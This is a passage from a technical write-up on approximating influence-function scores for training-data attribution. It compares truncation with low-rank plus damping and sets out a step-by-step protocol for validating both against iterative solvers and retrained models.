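For truncation at rank k, the correlation is close to √(k/(k + K)), where K is the number of eigenvalues above δ. At rank K, truncation still loses 29% of the correlation, while low-rank plus damping loses only 3%. The two sets of results don't conflict, because with the same eigenvectors the score can be nearly converged under low-rank plus damping and still far off under truncation.

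At rank 0, the low-rank-plus-damping approximation is just the dot product, which has a correlation of 0.18. The measured ratio on GPT2-small, 0.058 to 0.312, is also about 0.18. The match must be partly luck, since nobody has counted the eigenvalues above δ for GPT2-small.

The eigenvalues for LoRIF's compressed gradients decay more slowly, and an exponent of about 0.65 reproduces the shares of variance that Li and colleagues report for GPT2-small. For an MLP layer with 9,216 dimensions, keeping 2,048 directions and setting δ to a tenth of their average eigenvalue, as LoRIF does, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.9 for low-rank plus damping and 0.6 for truncation, which deletes the remaining directions. If this is right, truncation would have cut the LDS from 0.214 to about 0.12, instead of to 0.208.

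None of these experiments tests that prediction, because too much else differs between them. Wang and colleagues studied small image classifiers, used all the parameters, took approximate eigenvectors from EK-FAC and chose very light damping. Li and colleagues studied a language model, randomly compressed the gradients first and chose δ from the top eigenvalues. δ differs even within LoRIF's comparison with the full inverse. At 2,048 directions, LoRIF's δ is probably about two and a half times LoGRA's in the MLP layers. Isolating the effect would require scoring the same model under both rules with the same eigenvectors and δ. This test is not hard to run, and it is worth running before relying on truncated scores.

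### A protocol for one's own model

The test compares the rules first with each other, then with an iterative solver, and finally with retrained models. Each stage takes more compute than the one before.

1. Fix δ and the matrix. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the safest choice, and δ must stay the same at every rank and in the solver. LoRIF's rule for setting δ changes it whenever r changes, which would confuse a sweep.
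2. Choose about 50 queries and a few thousand training examples. Most of the examples should be random, and the rest should be the top-scoring ones for each query.
3. Compute the eigenvectors once, at the highest affordable rank, and discard those with large residuals.
4. Compute both scores at ranks 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on. Each new direction adds one term to a running sum, so a single set of projected gradients, plus q·g for each pair, is enough for the whole sweep.
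5. For five or ten of the queries, solve (G + δI)x = q with an iterative solver on the same data. The reference score of each example is x·g.
6. At every rank, calculate the correlation between each low-rank score and the reference, one query at a time, and count how many of the reference's top 20 examples each rule recovers.

The solver needs as much care as the eigenvectors. For a plain solver, the implicit damping 1/(αJ) should be well below δ. On a ResNet-18 with a largest eigenvalue of 270, keeping this damping below a tenth of δ = 0.01 takes at least 270,000 steps. Conjugate gradient or ASTRA should need far fewer, but conjugate gradient needs a fixed sample of data because it works poorly with a different random batch at each step.

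One can check convergence by computing the residual r = (G + δI)x − q. The error in x is at most ‖r‖/δ, and it comes close to this limit when r lies in flat directions. With δ = 0.01, a residual of 1% of ‖q‖ allows an error in x as large as ‖q‖. It is safer to continue until ‖r‖/δ is small compared with ‖x‖.

Correlations should be calculated for each query and then averaged. Chen and colleagues point out that total squared error gives the most weight to queries with large scores, while the LDS weights all queries equally. A method can therefore reproduce the pooled scores well and still fail on most queries. The test also counts how many of the top examples a method recovers, because a high correlation over all examples can hide the loss of the few that matter most.

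The next step depends on which rules match the reference. If both do at a practical rank, truncation is accurate enough for this δ and has the advantage of a small cache. If only low-rank plus damping does, the flat directions matter and should stay in the score. If neither does, many eigenvalues above δ lie outside the top eigenspace, and the options are a higher rank, heavier damping or a method that estimates the curvature in all directions. Heavier damping changes the target as well as the approximation, so one should solve for the reference again.

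Agreement with the solver shows only that the algebra is right. Retraining is still needed to test whether the damped score predicts how data affects the model. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models are enough to estimate an LDS. Li and colleagues trained 500 for GPT2-small, five on each of 100 random halves of the training data. It is best to test the reference, truncation and low-rank plus damping scores against the same retrained models and compare their LDS values query by query, because all three then share much of the noise.

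With 100 subsets, the correlation for a single query has a standard error of about 0.1. Averaging over queries reduces this, but the errors don't cancel completely because every query depends on the same 100 subsets. Li and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling the queries, which leaves out the noise from the choice of subsets. Park and colleagues resampled the subsets.

When an LDS takes too much compute, it may be feasible to test a smaller copy of the problem. The single-deletion test on 1,024 sequences took 2,550 training runs, but these were so short that they together processed about as much text as 11 runs on the full corpus. The test shows whether the scoring code and the choice of rule work in a setting like the real one. It can't confirm the choice of rank, because a curvature matrix built from 1,024 examples has far fewer active directions than one built from millions.

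Another option is to remove the top-scoring examples for a few queries and retrain. Li and colleagues did this for ten queries, with three seeds each, and measured perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. Removing the top 1% of examples raised perplexity by 2.87 with LoRIF's ranking and by 2.77 with LoGRA's, but this difference is well within the uncertainty. Ten queries can be enough to detect a ranking that doesn't work at all, but many more are needed to tell two good ones apart.

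If the converged reference scores predict the results of retraining poorly, a higher rank is unlikely to help, because the low-rank scores would only converge to the same poor predictions. It is then better to change δ, average the scores over several trained models, or use a method that follows the training run.
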